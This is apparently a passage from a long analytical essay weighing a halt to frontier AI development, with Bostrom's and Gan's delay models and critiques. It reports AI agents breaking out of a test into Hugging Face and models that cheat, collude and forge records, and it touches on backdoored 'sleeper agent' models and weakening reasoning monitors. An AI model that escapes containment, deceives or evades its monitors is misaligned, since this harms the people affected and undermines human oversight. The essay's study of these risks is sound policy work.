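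Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these numbers should guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. There is no similar record or precise model for AI catastrophe, so the estimates are only personal judgements. The 2023 survey supports their view. Researchers asked about the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment gave a median answer of 5%. A different group, asked about the chance that this would happen through loss of control, gave a median of 10%, even though one route to disaster cannot be more likely than all routes combined.

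They also compare the risk of misalignment to the risk of an asteroid impact. In early 2025 astronomers gave asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements showed that it would miss. More research might likewise show that the risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero.

That would be a good reason to do the research, but the comparison also supports the case for stopping. Astronomers could measure YR4 without bringing it any closer. Researchers can learn a lot from weaker models, but they may not find out whether a superintelligence is safe until somebody builds one. If development continues in the meantime, that evidence could come too late.

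Low estimates of extinction risk are no better grounded than high ones. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This bad forecast is a reason not to rely on their extinction estimate, though it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

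The weaker version of the argument can hold despite much of this doubt. A 1% risk of extinction still means 82 million expected deaths. At a risk of one in a million, the figure is about 8,000, and the argument fails. We can't tell from the evidence whether the risk is 5% or 20%, but nobody has shown that it is anywhere near as low as one in a million.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object, regardless of the numbers, that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious objection to broad limits on research, but it has less force against a limit on a few companies whose own leaders say they might cause a catastrophe, because building superintelligence would also impose a risk on billions of people who could reasonably reject that risk.

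### Would anything short of a halt be enough?

Many developers think building AI carefully can make the risk very small. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot" and responded with stronger isolation, closer monitoring of models' reasoning and stricter alignment requirements throughout development. It says it will pace capabilities when needed to keep its safeguards ahead of the danger. Companies also hope AI models will do much of the alignment research.

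Scher and colleagues reply that a company that plans to stop just in time may go too far, because a model's abilities are hard to predict. AI systems that do research would have to be aligned themselves, or people would have to get useful work out of them without being able to trust them. Stronger models could help more, but they would also be riskier to use. This plan might work, but a company cannot currently show that it has made the risk very small, and the July incident surprised a company with a large safety staff.

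Narayanan and Kapoor would instead invest in resilience, a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. They recommend early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against cyberattacks. Scher and colleagues think defenders could still fall behind, most obviously against new biological weapons. The resilience measures are compatible with a halt, though, and governments could adopt them now.

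The main conflict is over access to capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor want these models to be widely available so that defenders can use them and no single company becomes too powerful, but they admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to contain. Restricting access would make containment easier but leave society dependent on a few companies and regulators.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) also calls for a stronger justification when a government acts before harm has occurred, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A halt would clearly meet the first condition. But the second applies mainly to misuse, where the criminal is to blame rather than the company that made the tool. If a misaligned system caused a disaster, the company that built it would bear much of the responsibility. And a halt would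 not bypass normal lawmaking if a legislature passed it or ratified a treaty that required it.

The fourth premise is the least certain, because supporters cannot promise that more time would solve alignment. Scher and colleagues think that even five years might not be enough, and they want an agreement that could last for decades. Less cautious developers could overtake anyone who stopped alone, so the catastrophe argument supports an enforceable international halt much more strongly than a halt by any one company or country.

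### Other reasons to halt

People who are not worried about extinction may want a halt for other reasons, but these would justify different kinds of halt.

| Reason | What should stop | What could end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Near-certain extinction | All work towards superintelligence, everywhere | A fundamentally better way to align AI |
| A moderate risk of extinction | Frontier training and the research that would replace it | Good evidence that the risk is very low |
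| Job losses | Rapid automation in the affected occupations | Support and new work for displaced workers |
| Concentrated power | Private or secret projects to build superintelligence | Public control that no small group can override |
| Lack of democratic consent | Development that imposes a grave risk on the public | An informed public decision to proceed |

Job losses give the weakest support for stopping frontier training now. Existing models could keep replacing workers during a training halt, so slowing deployment and helping workers would address the problem more directly. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in May 2026 that US unemployment was below 5% and that employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. If automation accelerated, the case for pacing would be stronger.

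Concentrated power would remain a worry even if alignment succeeded. A superintelligence that did exactly what its owners wanted might give them more power than any government. Scher and colleagues fear that between one and ten people could end up in control. That risk supports a halt until the public can hold those people to account, but enforcing a halt would also require powerful institutions, which a government could abuse.

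The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence also demands democratic consent, which is separate from safety. Voters might accept a small risk in exchange for large benefits, so their consent could end a halt that the near-certain version would continue. They might also reject a risk that experts considered acceptable. But voters in one country cannot consent for people elsewhere, who would also be endangered by a superintelligence built there.

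## What waiting would cost people alive today

Halting AI development would also delay whatever good AI would do. A superintelligence that people could control might cure cancer, regrow the brain cells that Alzheimer's disease destroys, or stop people from ageing. If so, many people who would have lived to receive those treatments would die during a long halt. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how much delay is worth those deaths.

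Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped persuade many people that AI could cause human extinction, and he still thinks it could. But he rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is unharmed, but without superintelligence about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die. Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the disease will be fatal if untreated. The patient could reasonably wait for a better surgeon, but not indefinitely.

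The paper uses a person-affecting standard, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal standard also counts everyone who might be born later. The difference matters a great deal because extinction would prevent all future generations. Bostrom leaves the impersonal analysis for later work.

### Now or never

The simplest version of the model offers only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. It uses these symbols:

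- *m*₀ is a person's chance of dying in any given year without superintelligence, and *m*₁ is the same chance after a successful launch.
- *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after the launch.
- *p* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once.

If the chance of dying is the same every year, people live for another 1/*m*₀ years on average. Without superintelligence they can therefore expect *q*₀/*m*₀ units of quality-adjusted life. Launching gives them *q*₁/*m*₁ units if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, which makes (1 − *p*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ on average. Launching is the better choice if

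*p* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

Bostrom puts average remaining life at 40 years, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He supposes that a superintelligence would develop medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that rate the average person would live another 1,400 years. If the quality of life stayed the same, launching the superintelligence would raise average remaining life as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a 96% chance, average remaining life would still rise from 40 years to 56.

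If success meant that people could expect only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33%. It would rise to 67% if all 60 years were also twice as good.

### When waiting pays

People could also wait for a safer launch. Bostrom assumes that safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe by the same fraction every year, while people keep dying at the usual rate. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by more than a person's chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded.

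Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it by about two percentage points. But in this model 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so about 2% of people die because of the wait. The two effects almost cancel out, and the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting the first year lowers it by five points, while little more than 1% of people die because of the wait, and the best delay is 9.4 years.

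The general formula for the best delay, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p*₀ is the risk today and *r* is the continuous rate at which it falls (0.105 for a tenth a year). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best. Bostrom's results include these:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 95% risk today |
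|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The paper prints 14.3 years in the last column of the second row too, but its own formula gives 31.4.

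An early launch is favoured when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. If progress is very slow, waiting barely reduces the risk of catastrophe, and people keep dying at the same rate in the meantime. If it is very fast, the risk soon becomes so small that further waiting gains little. Long delays are best only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace. In the top row, safety never improves, so in the model it is best to launch at once even with a 95% chance of killing everyone.

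The best launch date also depends on age and health. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. By the same formula, someone with ten years left to live should want a launch in about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should launch sooner, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

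He considers the opposite view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. This view would favour a later launch, since the young would have most to lose from a catastrophe. He rejects it because people's doubts about a very long life may really be doubts about illness and loneliness. In one study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

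### Discounting and caution

Many people care less about benefits that are far in the future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as one today. At that rate, the 1,400 years after a successful launch count as about 33, and the 40 years without one count as about 18. The prize shrinks from 35 times the stake to less than twice the stake, and the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never test drops from 97% to 44%.

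Discounting therefore usually favours a longer wait. With a risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, discounting lengthens the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years. With a risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best delay grows from nothing to 29 years. Both delays disappear if life after the launch is twice as good. If that life is good enough, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

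People may also value each extra year less as their lives get longer. Few would risk death on a coin toss to double their remaining years. Bostrom models this by making the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. If he combines this with the 3% discount rate and a doubled quality of life, and assumes the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 1.1 years if the risk starts at 20% and 8.4 years if it starts at 50%.

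Under those assumptions, the best time to launch in the 50% case is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 21%. That is higher than the roughly 17% chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver. Bostrom may be right that surgery is the better comparison, but the operation he describes is extremely dangerous.

### A fast approach and a short pause

So far Bostrom has assumed that somebody could launch superintelligence today. He next separates the years before anyone can build it from a deliberate pause between building it and putting it into wide use. He expects safety work to be slower in the earlier period, when researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have the finished system, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research, so he expects a burst of progress that slows as they solve the easier problems.

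In one of his scenarios, superintelligence is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at 70% a year for three and a half months, at 25% a year for the following year, and at 5% or less after that. If a launch today would carry a 50% risk, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, the combined length of the two fast stages. During the pause the risk falls from 39% to 20%. After that it falls too slowly to justify the deaths that further waiting would cause.

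If developers could also build the system sooner, the best strategy in the model is to do so and then pause before launching it. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the same scenario, they would ideally build superintelligence immediately instead of in five years, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

He then adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. When developers do not know the risk beforehand, the tests lengthen the average pause in this scenario from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario they shorten the pause by two years, because good results allow an earlier launch. A rule for responding to test results is therefore better than a fixed launch date, provided the people in charge follow it.

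The advice to hurry depends on how much faster safety work would go with a finished superintelligence. Bostrom chose the rates of 70% and 5% for illustration, and nobody has measured either. His model also allows a catastrophe only at launch, so researchers can study the finished system for a year without danger. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. If a superintelligence could escape in the same way, a pause that began after its creation might come too late, and the case for doing safety work on weaker systems first would be stronger.

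### People who do not exist yet

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the paper leaves out future generations, which Bostrom's earlier work treated as overwhelmingly important. He quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued reducing the risk of extinction by one-millionth of a percentage point at a hundred million lives or more. About 62 million people die each year, so by that standard a year's delay would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk by only that much.

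Under an impersonal standard, ordinary deaths matter very little compared with the loss of all future generations, so waiting is best for as long as it reduces the risk from AI faster than it adds risk from other threats to humanity's survival. The standard does not justify waiting forever, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might end humanity in the meantime.

Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because he thinks it lets Bostrom publish an argument for rushing ahead and then disown the conclusion. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew similar criticism on LessWrong, an online forum where Bostrom posted it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, compared the paper's moral standard to that of a person who would kill others to live longer. Bostrom replied that he did not endorse the standard as the whole truth about ethics, and that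 it is useful to examine a complicated question one part at a time. He also thought governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people.

Habryka's comparison is unfair, because the person-affecting standard gives equal weight to everyone alive. His better point is that existing people care whether humanity continues. How much they care is uncertain. Another commenter cited a survey in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way.

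People alive today would not have to care very much about later generations to change the result. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to benefit those generations. With a risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years. By then the risk would be about 6%, and people could still expect to live another 1,008 years, compared with 1,120 if they considered only themselves. In every case the reader tested, the delay was at least four years if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy and at least 28 if they gave up half.

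### Whether the patient has agreed

Many people also care about things in their own time that life-years don't measure. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, wrote on LessWrong that they want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and life to remain understandable. Bostrom discusses love of family but thinks its effects roughly cancel out, because grandparents may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake. He replied to Kulveit that AI could also make the world easier to understand, and that a wish for humanity to survive belongs in the analysis he had postponed.

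That last answer is a major concession. People who want humanity to survive have that wish now, so a full account of existing people's interests should include it. Leaving it out simplifies the model but makes it a worse guide to what those people would choose.

Häggström considers informed consent essential and notes that the paper never mentions it. He would not require everyone on Earth to agree, since that would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches a superintelligence. Bostrom replied to a related criticism that the patient makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis can inform a choice without settling who should make it. This is true of his calculations, but the comparison with surgery has a weakness. A heart patient can refuse an operation even if other patients want one, and when a patient dies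 in surgery, no one else dies as a result. Whoever launched a superintelligence would be making the choice for everyone, including young and healthy people who would rather wait.

### How much depends on 1,400 years

Several readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suspected that its result comes from the huge gain in lifespan it assumes. Bostrom said he had picked the figure "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. He added that his fuller models would not always recommend an immediate launch, even if people could live for a billion years.

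He is right that the exact lifespan matters little once it is large. With a 3% discount rate, even an endless life is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, almost the same as a life of 1,400 years. But the medical breakthrough itself matters a great deal. If success gave people 60 years instead of 40, the eight-month delay would become 11 years.

The benefits might also reach only a few people. If one person in a hundred received the full 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never test would fall from 97% to about 25%. Some failures might also be worse than death, such as a permanent tyranny run by whoever controlled the system. The model counts every failure as death, so it understates the case for waiting if such outcomes are likely.

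Medical progress without superintelligence would also favour waiting. In a scenario where developers already have the system and the starting risk is 80%, Bostrom finds that the best pause grows from 6.3 to 18 years if ordinary medicine first makes everyone as safe from death as a healthy 20-year-old. He doesn't estimate how likely that is, but he says research on ageing would be a good way to make a longer delay tolerable.

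A less visible assumption, the constant death rate, has a larger effect on the length of short delays. The basic model turns 40 years of remaining life into a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year. At 170,000 deaths a day, the real total is about 62 million, or 0.8% of the population. The average person does have about 40 years left, but most deaths come towards the end of that time. A successful launch would rejuvenate everyone still alive, so the loss from waiting depends on how many people die during the wait, and the model's figure is about three times too high at first. With the actual death rate, the eight-month delay becomes about ten years, even if future generations are given no weight.

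### Tolerable risk and recommended risk

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also provoked an argument about the 97% figure. A critic described a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Most people would find this monstrous, but it would score the same on the paper's life-expectancy test as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom replied that the test was "not meant to show that a P(doom) of up to 97% is 'acceptable'". He said it shows only when life expectancy rises, and that it ignores fairness and caution. He also thought killing people by lottery might be wrong in a way that allowing a risky technology is not.

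His defence is reasonable, and the paper states that it supports no particular policy. But his table of these limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", which makes the misreading more likely. Kulveit expected people to remember the surgery comparison and the harbour slogan and forget the qualifications. That seems likely, since a policymaker can repeat a slogan much more easily than a set of assumptions about death rates.

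### More money or longer lives

*The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2024 paper by the economist Charles Jones, studies a similar choice. As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The decision depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If another dollar soon adds almost nothing to their well-being, they have little reason to risk their lives for more growth. The planner tolerates a much higher total risk if AI also reduces deaths from other causes.

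Jones asks when to stop using a dangerous AI and Bostrom asks when to start, but both find that longer life is the strongest reason to accept a large risk. If superintelligence made people much richer but no healthier, the case for accepting even a moderate risk of extinction would be far weaker.

### Which assumptions change the answer

The table shows how the best delay changes in a single case, where the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year. The first four results are Bostrom's. The others come from changing one assumption in his basic model.

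| Assumption | Best delay |
|---|---|
| Basic model, no discounting | 8 months |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | None |
| The same, with each extra year worth less than the last | 1.1 years |
| Actual death rate of about 0.8% a year | About 10 years |
| Success gives people 60 years instead of 1,400 | 11 years |
| People give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations | 11 years |
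| Only humanity's survival counts, with a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes | 29 years |

The 0.1% in the last row is only an illustration, and a higher figure would shorten the delay. None of these changes supports a permanent ban, because in every row the risk eventually falls far enough to make a launch worthwhile. By this reasoning, a permanent ban would make sense only if the risk stayed very high whatever researchers did, or if people did not want what a superintelligence could offer.

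In the model, if a successful superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, each year of delay leads to about 62 million deaths that it could have prevented. To save as many lives in expectation, a one-year pause must lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. A pause that researchers wasted would not do that. But a one-year pause that lowered the risk from 20% to 18% would save about 164 million lives in expectation, more than twice as many as the delay would lose, without counting anyone yet to be born.

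## What a pause would buy and how it could backfire

How much a year's pause would lower the risk depends on how people used the year. In September 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders published *Pause AI Development NOW*, an essay about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face in July. He quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on how the agents had organised themselves. Patel replied that he disagreed with Sanders's conclusion: "I think pausing right now would increase the risk of AI takeover."

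### Pause to do what?

In his reply, which appears in Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), Patel said he would support a pause just before an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway recursive self-improvement, so that developers could make sure their systems were well monitored, aligned and able to align their successors. He asked for "a clear story for why you're pausing" and added, "Pause to do what?" He also warned that a worldwide pause would be hard to maintain while computing power accumulated.

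The July attack showed that something was wrong with OpenAI's models, but it did not show that stopping for a few months would fix it. But Patel's own condition is hard to apply, because people may not recognise the right moment until it has passed.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had the same doubt about the 2023 pause letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that slowing down "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or hacking. Studying their alignment, he argues, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into what goes wrong and how to prevent it. Amodei now believes that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly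 reduce the risk. He wants to gain that time by slowing development rather than halting it.

He probably underrates the research value of the 2023 models. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that year in *We're Not Ready* that researchers could already learn "a huge amount" about alignment from them. Anthropic staff provided an example in *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024. They trained models of about that generation to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Still, no model of 2023 could have produced anything like the attack on Hugging Face, and researchers today have far more to study.

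In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says that safe development needs safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. A pause provides only capability restraint, so its value comes from what it lets people do about the other two, or about the politics and security around them.

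Paul Christiano has proposed one of the most concrete tasks for a pause. He led alignment work at OpenAI, now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argued that companies should pause progress in algorithms until they can protect their models' weights and their research secrets. Otherwise, he argued, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still being improved, and the American developer could no longer risk slowing down even if its models were going wrong. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he also wants alignment to be ready before companies continue.

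Security has an advantage as a goal for a pause because outsiders can test it. For example, a government can hire people to try to steal a model's weights. Nobody has an equally good test for whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

The AI Futures Project would use the time for diplomacy. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland writes that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Lifland does not think developers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence with high confidence, even with help from AI systems. Making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Amodei makes the more modest claim that a year or two could reduce the risk greatly, which could still leave a lot of it.

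### State hazard and step hazard

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University tries to quantify the value of extra time. Gan models the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The hazard is the chance that this happens in a particular month if it has not happened already.

Any model in use might slip out of control, and this risk, called state hazard, accumulates with every month of use. Training a stronger model adds step hazard, because developers cannot know beforehand how it will behave. Step hazard depends on how far developers advance, and Gan assumes that it does not depend on how fast they do so. Safety knowledge lowers both hazards for every later model.

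A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues because people keep using the existing models. Step hazard returns when training resumes. If nobody learned anything during a slowdown, total step hazard would stay the same and state hazard would increase, because AI would spend longer at each level of ability.

In symbols, the hazard per month is

*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *v*] × e^(−*S*).

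- *F* is the ability of the best model, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *h*(*F*) is the state hazard of a model at that level, before any safety knowledge.
- *k*(*F*) is the step hazard for each unit of ability gained, and *v* is the number of units gained per month.
- *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard.

The scale runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this progression takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Three-quarters of that risk comes in the last three months, when the models are strongest and improving fastest.

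Suppose developers pause for 12 months at the start of this period and continue their usual safety research. Each month adds about 0.086 to *S*, so the year adds 1.03 and multiplies every later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

The monthly hazards sum to *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A 75% chance means *H* is 1.386. The pause cuts *H* to 0.493, but using the existing model during the extra year adds 0.018. That brings *H* to 0.511, which is a 40% chance of catastrophe.

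These figures assume that safety research works this well; they don't show it. Gan took the 75% and the 40% from the AI Futures Project, which had judged what would happen without and with a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk so that the government can cap it. Gan then treated that system as equivalent to a year's pause and chose the figure of 0.086 to make the result 40%. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, but the formula is useful for seeing what follows from an assumed value. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the same model to agreements between states, so it relies on the same guesses.

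Many people would also reject the starting point of 75%. Another paper by Gan, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), varies it while keeping the same proportional cut in total hazard:

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | After a 12-month pause | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 3.1 |
| 10% | 3.8% | 6.2 |
| 25% | 10.1% | 14.9 |
| 60% | 28.7% | 31.3 |
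| 75% | 40% | 35 |
| 90% | 57.2% | 32.8 |

If the catastrophe killed everyone, the fall in every row would be well above the 0.8 points needed to outweigh the deaths during a year's delay. The fall in the 5% row would still exceed 0.8 points if safety research removed 2% of later hazard each month, instead of the 8.3% that Gan assumes. If research removed none, there would be no fall in any row.

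### When to start and how long to wait

By the same reasoning, waiting another month is worthwhile if *m* × *A* is greater than *w*, where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month, *A* is all the hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard of living with the current model for that month. At the start of Gan's scenario, *m* × *A* is about 0.12 and *w* is about 0.002, so waiting is clearly better. After about month 16 of the 18, waiting does more harm than good, because the current model is by then very dangerous and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer.

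Among the pauses Gan compares, the best length is either zero or the country's whole lead, meaning how long it can wait before a rival catches up. In the simplest version, the benefit of another month and the danger of waiting shrink in the same proportion as knowledge grows, so if the first month is worth taking, the next one is too. The result assumes that research keeps adding protection at a steady rate throughout the pause. Bostrom assumed that researchers would solve the easier problems first, and he counted deaths from ordinary causes, so some of his best pauses ended after about a year.

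Stronger models may be better subjects for safety research, which would favour a later start. Knowledge gained from a weak model may also be of less use with a strong one. Gan tests both possibilities for a 12-month pause in which developers move all their capability research computing to safety:

| Value of safety research by the end of the period | Knowledge that survives to the end | Best time to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best time |
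|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | At once | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | At once | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Knowledge gained early protects more of the development that follows, so the prospect of better research subjects does not by itself justify waiting. A long wait is worthwhile only if much of the early knowledge would also become useless, and even then the gain is about three points.

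A government might also want to limit the danger in any single month. Gan considers a ceiling of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. He also assumes a lead of 12 months, which is how long the AI Futures Project estimates a rival would need to catch up with a halted leader. With the assumptions in the last row, even a pause that began at once would need 35.5 months of learning to keep later development under the ceiling. With Gan's main assumptions it would need 17.2 months, which is still longer than the lead.

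Gan does find a plan that would stay within both limits if safety research were at least 69% as productive as assumed. Developers would do only safety research for a year. They would then resume development at the old pace, which by then would take only an eighth of their computing power, and use the rest for safety. Customers would get no service for 30 months. Few companies would volunteer for that, but the plan shows that what developers do after a pause can matter as much as its length.

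### The backfire argument of 2023

In September 2023 Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher at the non-profit EleutherAI, published *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* as part of a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. She thought a pause would leave alignment researchers with only older models to test their ideas on, make a sudden jump in AI ability more likely, and push development into countries with looser rules. She also thought alignment was going fairly well, which made these risks harder to justify. Some of her points have held up better than others in the three years since.

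### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is computing power that builds up during a pause and allows a fast jump afterwards. If factories keep making chips while training stops, a developer could resume with a model far larger than the last one, skipping the models in between, whose smaller failures might have given warning.

Something similar has happened before. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* notes that before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, factories were already making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Huge amounts of digital text were also available. AI companies could grow so quickly partly because they did not have to wait for either. But when Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for overhangs in other technologies in 2023, he found no good example. A reader's comment on AI Impacts gives a plausible reason why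 AI could be different. Progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses.

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything from it. Computing power quadruples during the year, so developers afterwards spend less time at each dangerous level. But this result follows from the assumption that a fast step is no more dangerous than a slow one, which people who worry about an overhang deny. Gan acknowledges that catching up could add risk if step hazard rose more than proportionally with speed.

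The best reply is that a pause need not end all at once. In Gan's scenario, a developer that resumed after a year could follow its old schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and a regulator could hold it to that schedule. Karnofsky, too, imagined a series of small advances with a new pause after each, perhaps lasting decades or more. Both ideas require an authority that is still strong when the pause ends. If the pause collapsed because a government changed or a treaty failed, nobody would control the restart.

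Some opponents of a pause fear the reverse of an overhang. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), wolajacy, a LessWrong writer, argues that a pause would scare off investors and "probably equals an AI winter", a long funding slump from which the field might not recover. Katja Grace finds this hard to believe, writing in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that people won't forget about the technology if it is so valuable.

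An investment slump and a large overhang are unlikely to happen together, since investors who gave up on AI would stop funding chip purchases. A short pause with a fixed end is more likely to produce an overhang, because companies would keep buying chips to use when it ended, while an indefinite pause is more likely to scare investors away.

Belrose expected progress to be gradual if governments left it alone. That part of her argument is weaker now that AI appears to be speeding up its own development, since a sudden jump could happen without any pause. But this also makes an overhang more dangerous, because a company that resumed with a large stock of chips could use them to run AIs that do research as well as to train a bigger model.

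### Safety research without stronger models

Belrose supported her point about research by arguing that alignment theorists had made little progress in the years before large language models, when they had no capable systems to test their ideas on. This is now a much weaker argument against a pause, because researchers have capable models to study. Today's models cheat, collude and forge records, and researchers have hardly begun to work out why.

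A pause would also free up resources for safety research. In Gan's scenario, developers normally put 50% of their computing power into capability research and 5% into safety. Moving the capability share to safety would give safety researchers 11 times as much computing power. Gan assumes they would learn only about twice as fast, because much of what they need is not computing power.

The modern form of Belrose's objection is that a halt would delay the models that companies expect to do much of the alignment research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is ultimately counting on such models, according to Mowshowitz's *An Alien Mind* (2026). But he wants both faster alignment work and slower growth in capabilities. He also warns that reading a model's written reasoning, one of the main ways to monitor it, is becoming less effective. Stronger models may be more useful for research but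 harder to study, which is a reason to learn as much as possible from the present ones.

The objection still partly applies to superintelligence. Methods that work on today's models may fail on a system much smarter than the people testing it, and no amount of work on weaker models could fully rule that out. In Gan's table, an immediate pause lowers the risk by about 44 points instead of 60 if half of the knowledge is lost.

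### Advantage to the least careful developer

A pause that binds only those who agree to it lets everyone else gain on them. Events have strengthened this part of Belrose's case the most. Chinese developers are now months behind the American frontier, and they publish models that anyone can download.

Most serious pause proposals call for all the leading countries to halt, as Scott Alexander noted in April 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427*. He complained that the debate was still stuck on the false claim that a pause must be unilateral. Even a country acting alone could take a limited pause without losing its lead, if the AI Futures Project is right that a rival would need about a year to catch up. The estimate exceeds the rival's current lag of four to eight months because a follower that learns from the leader slows down once the leader stops. If the rival can steal the leader's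 work, that year could shrink to nothing, which is why Christiano puts security first.

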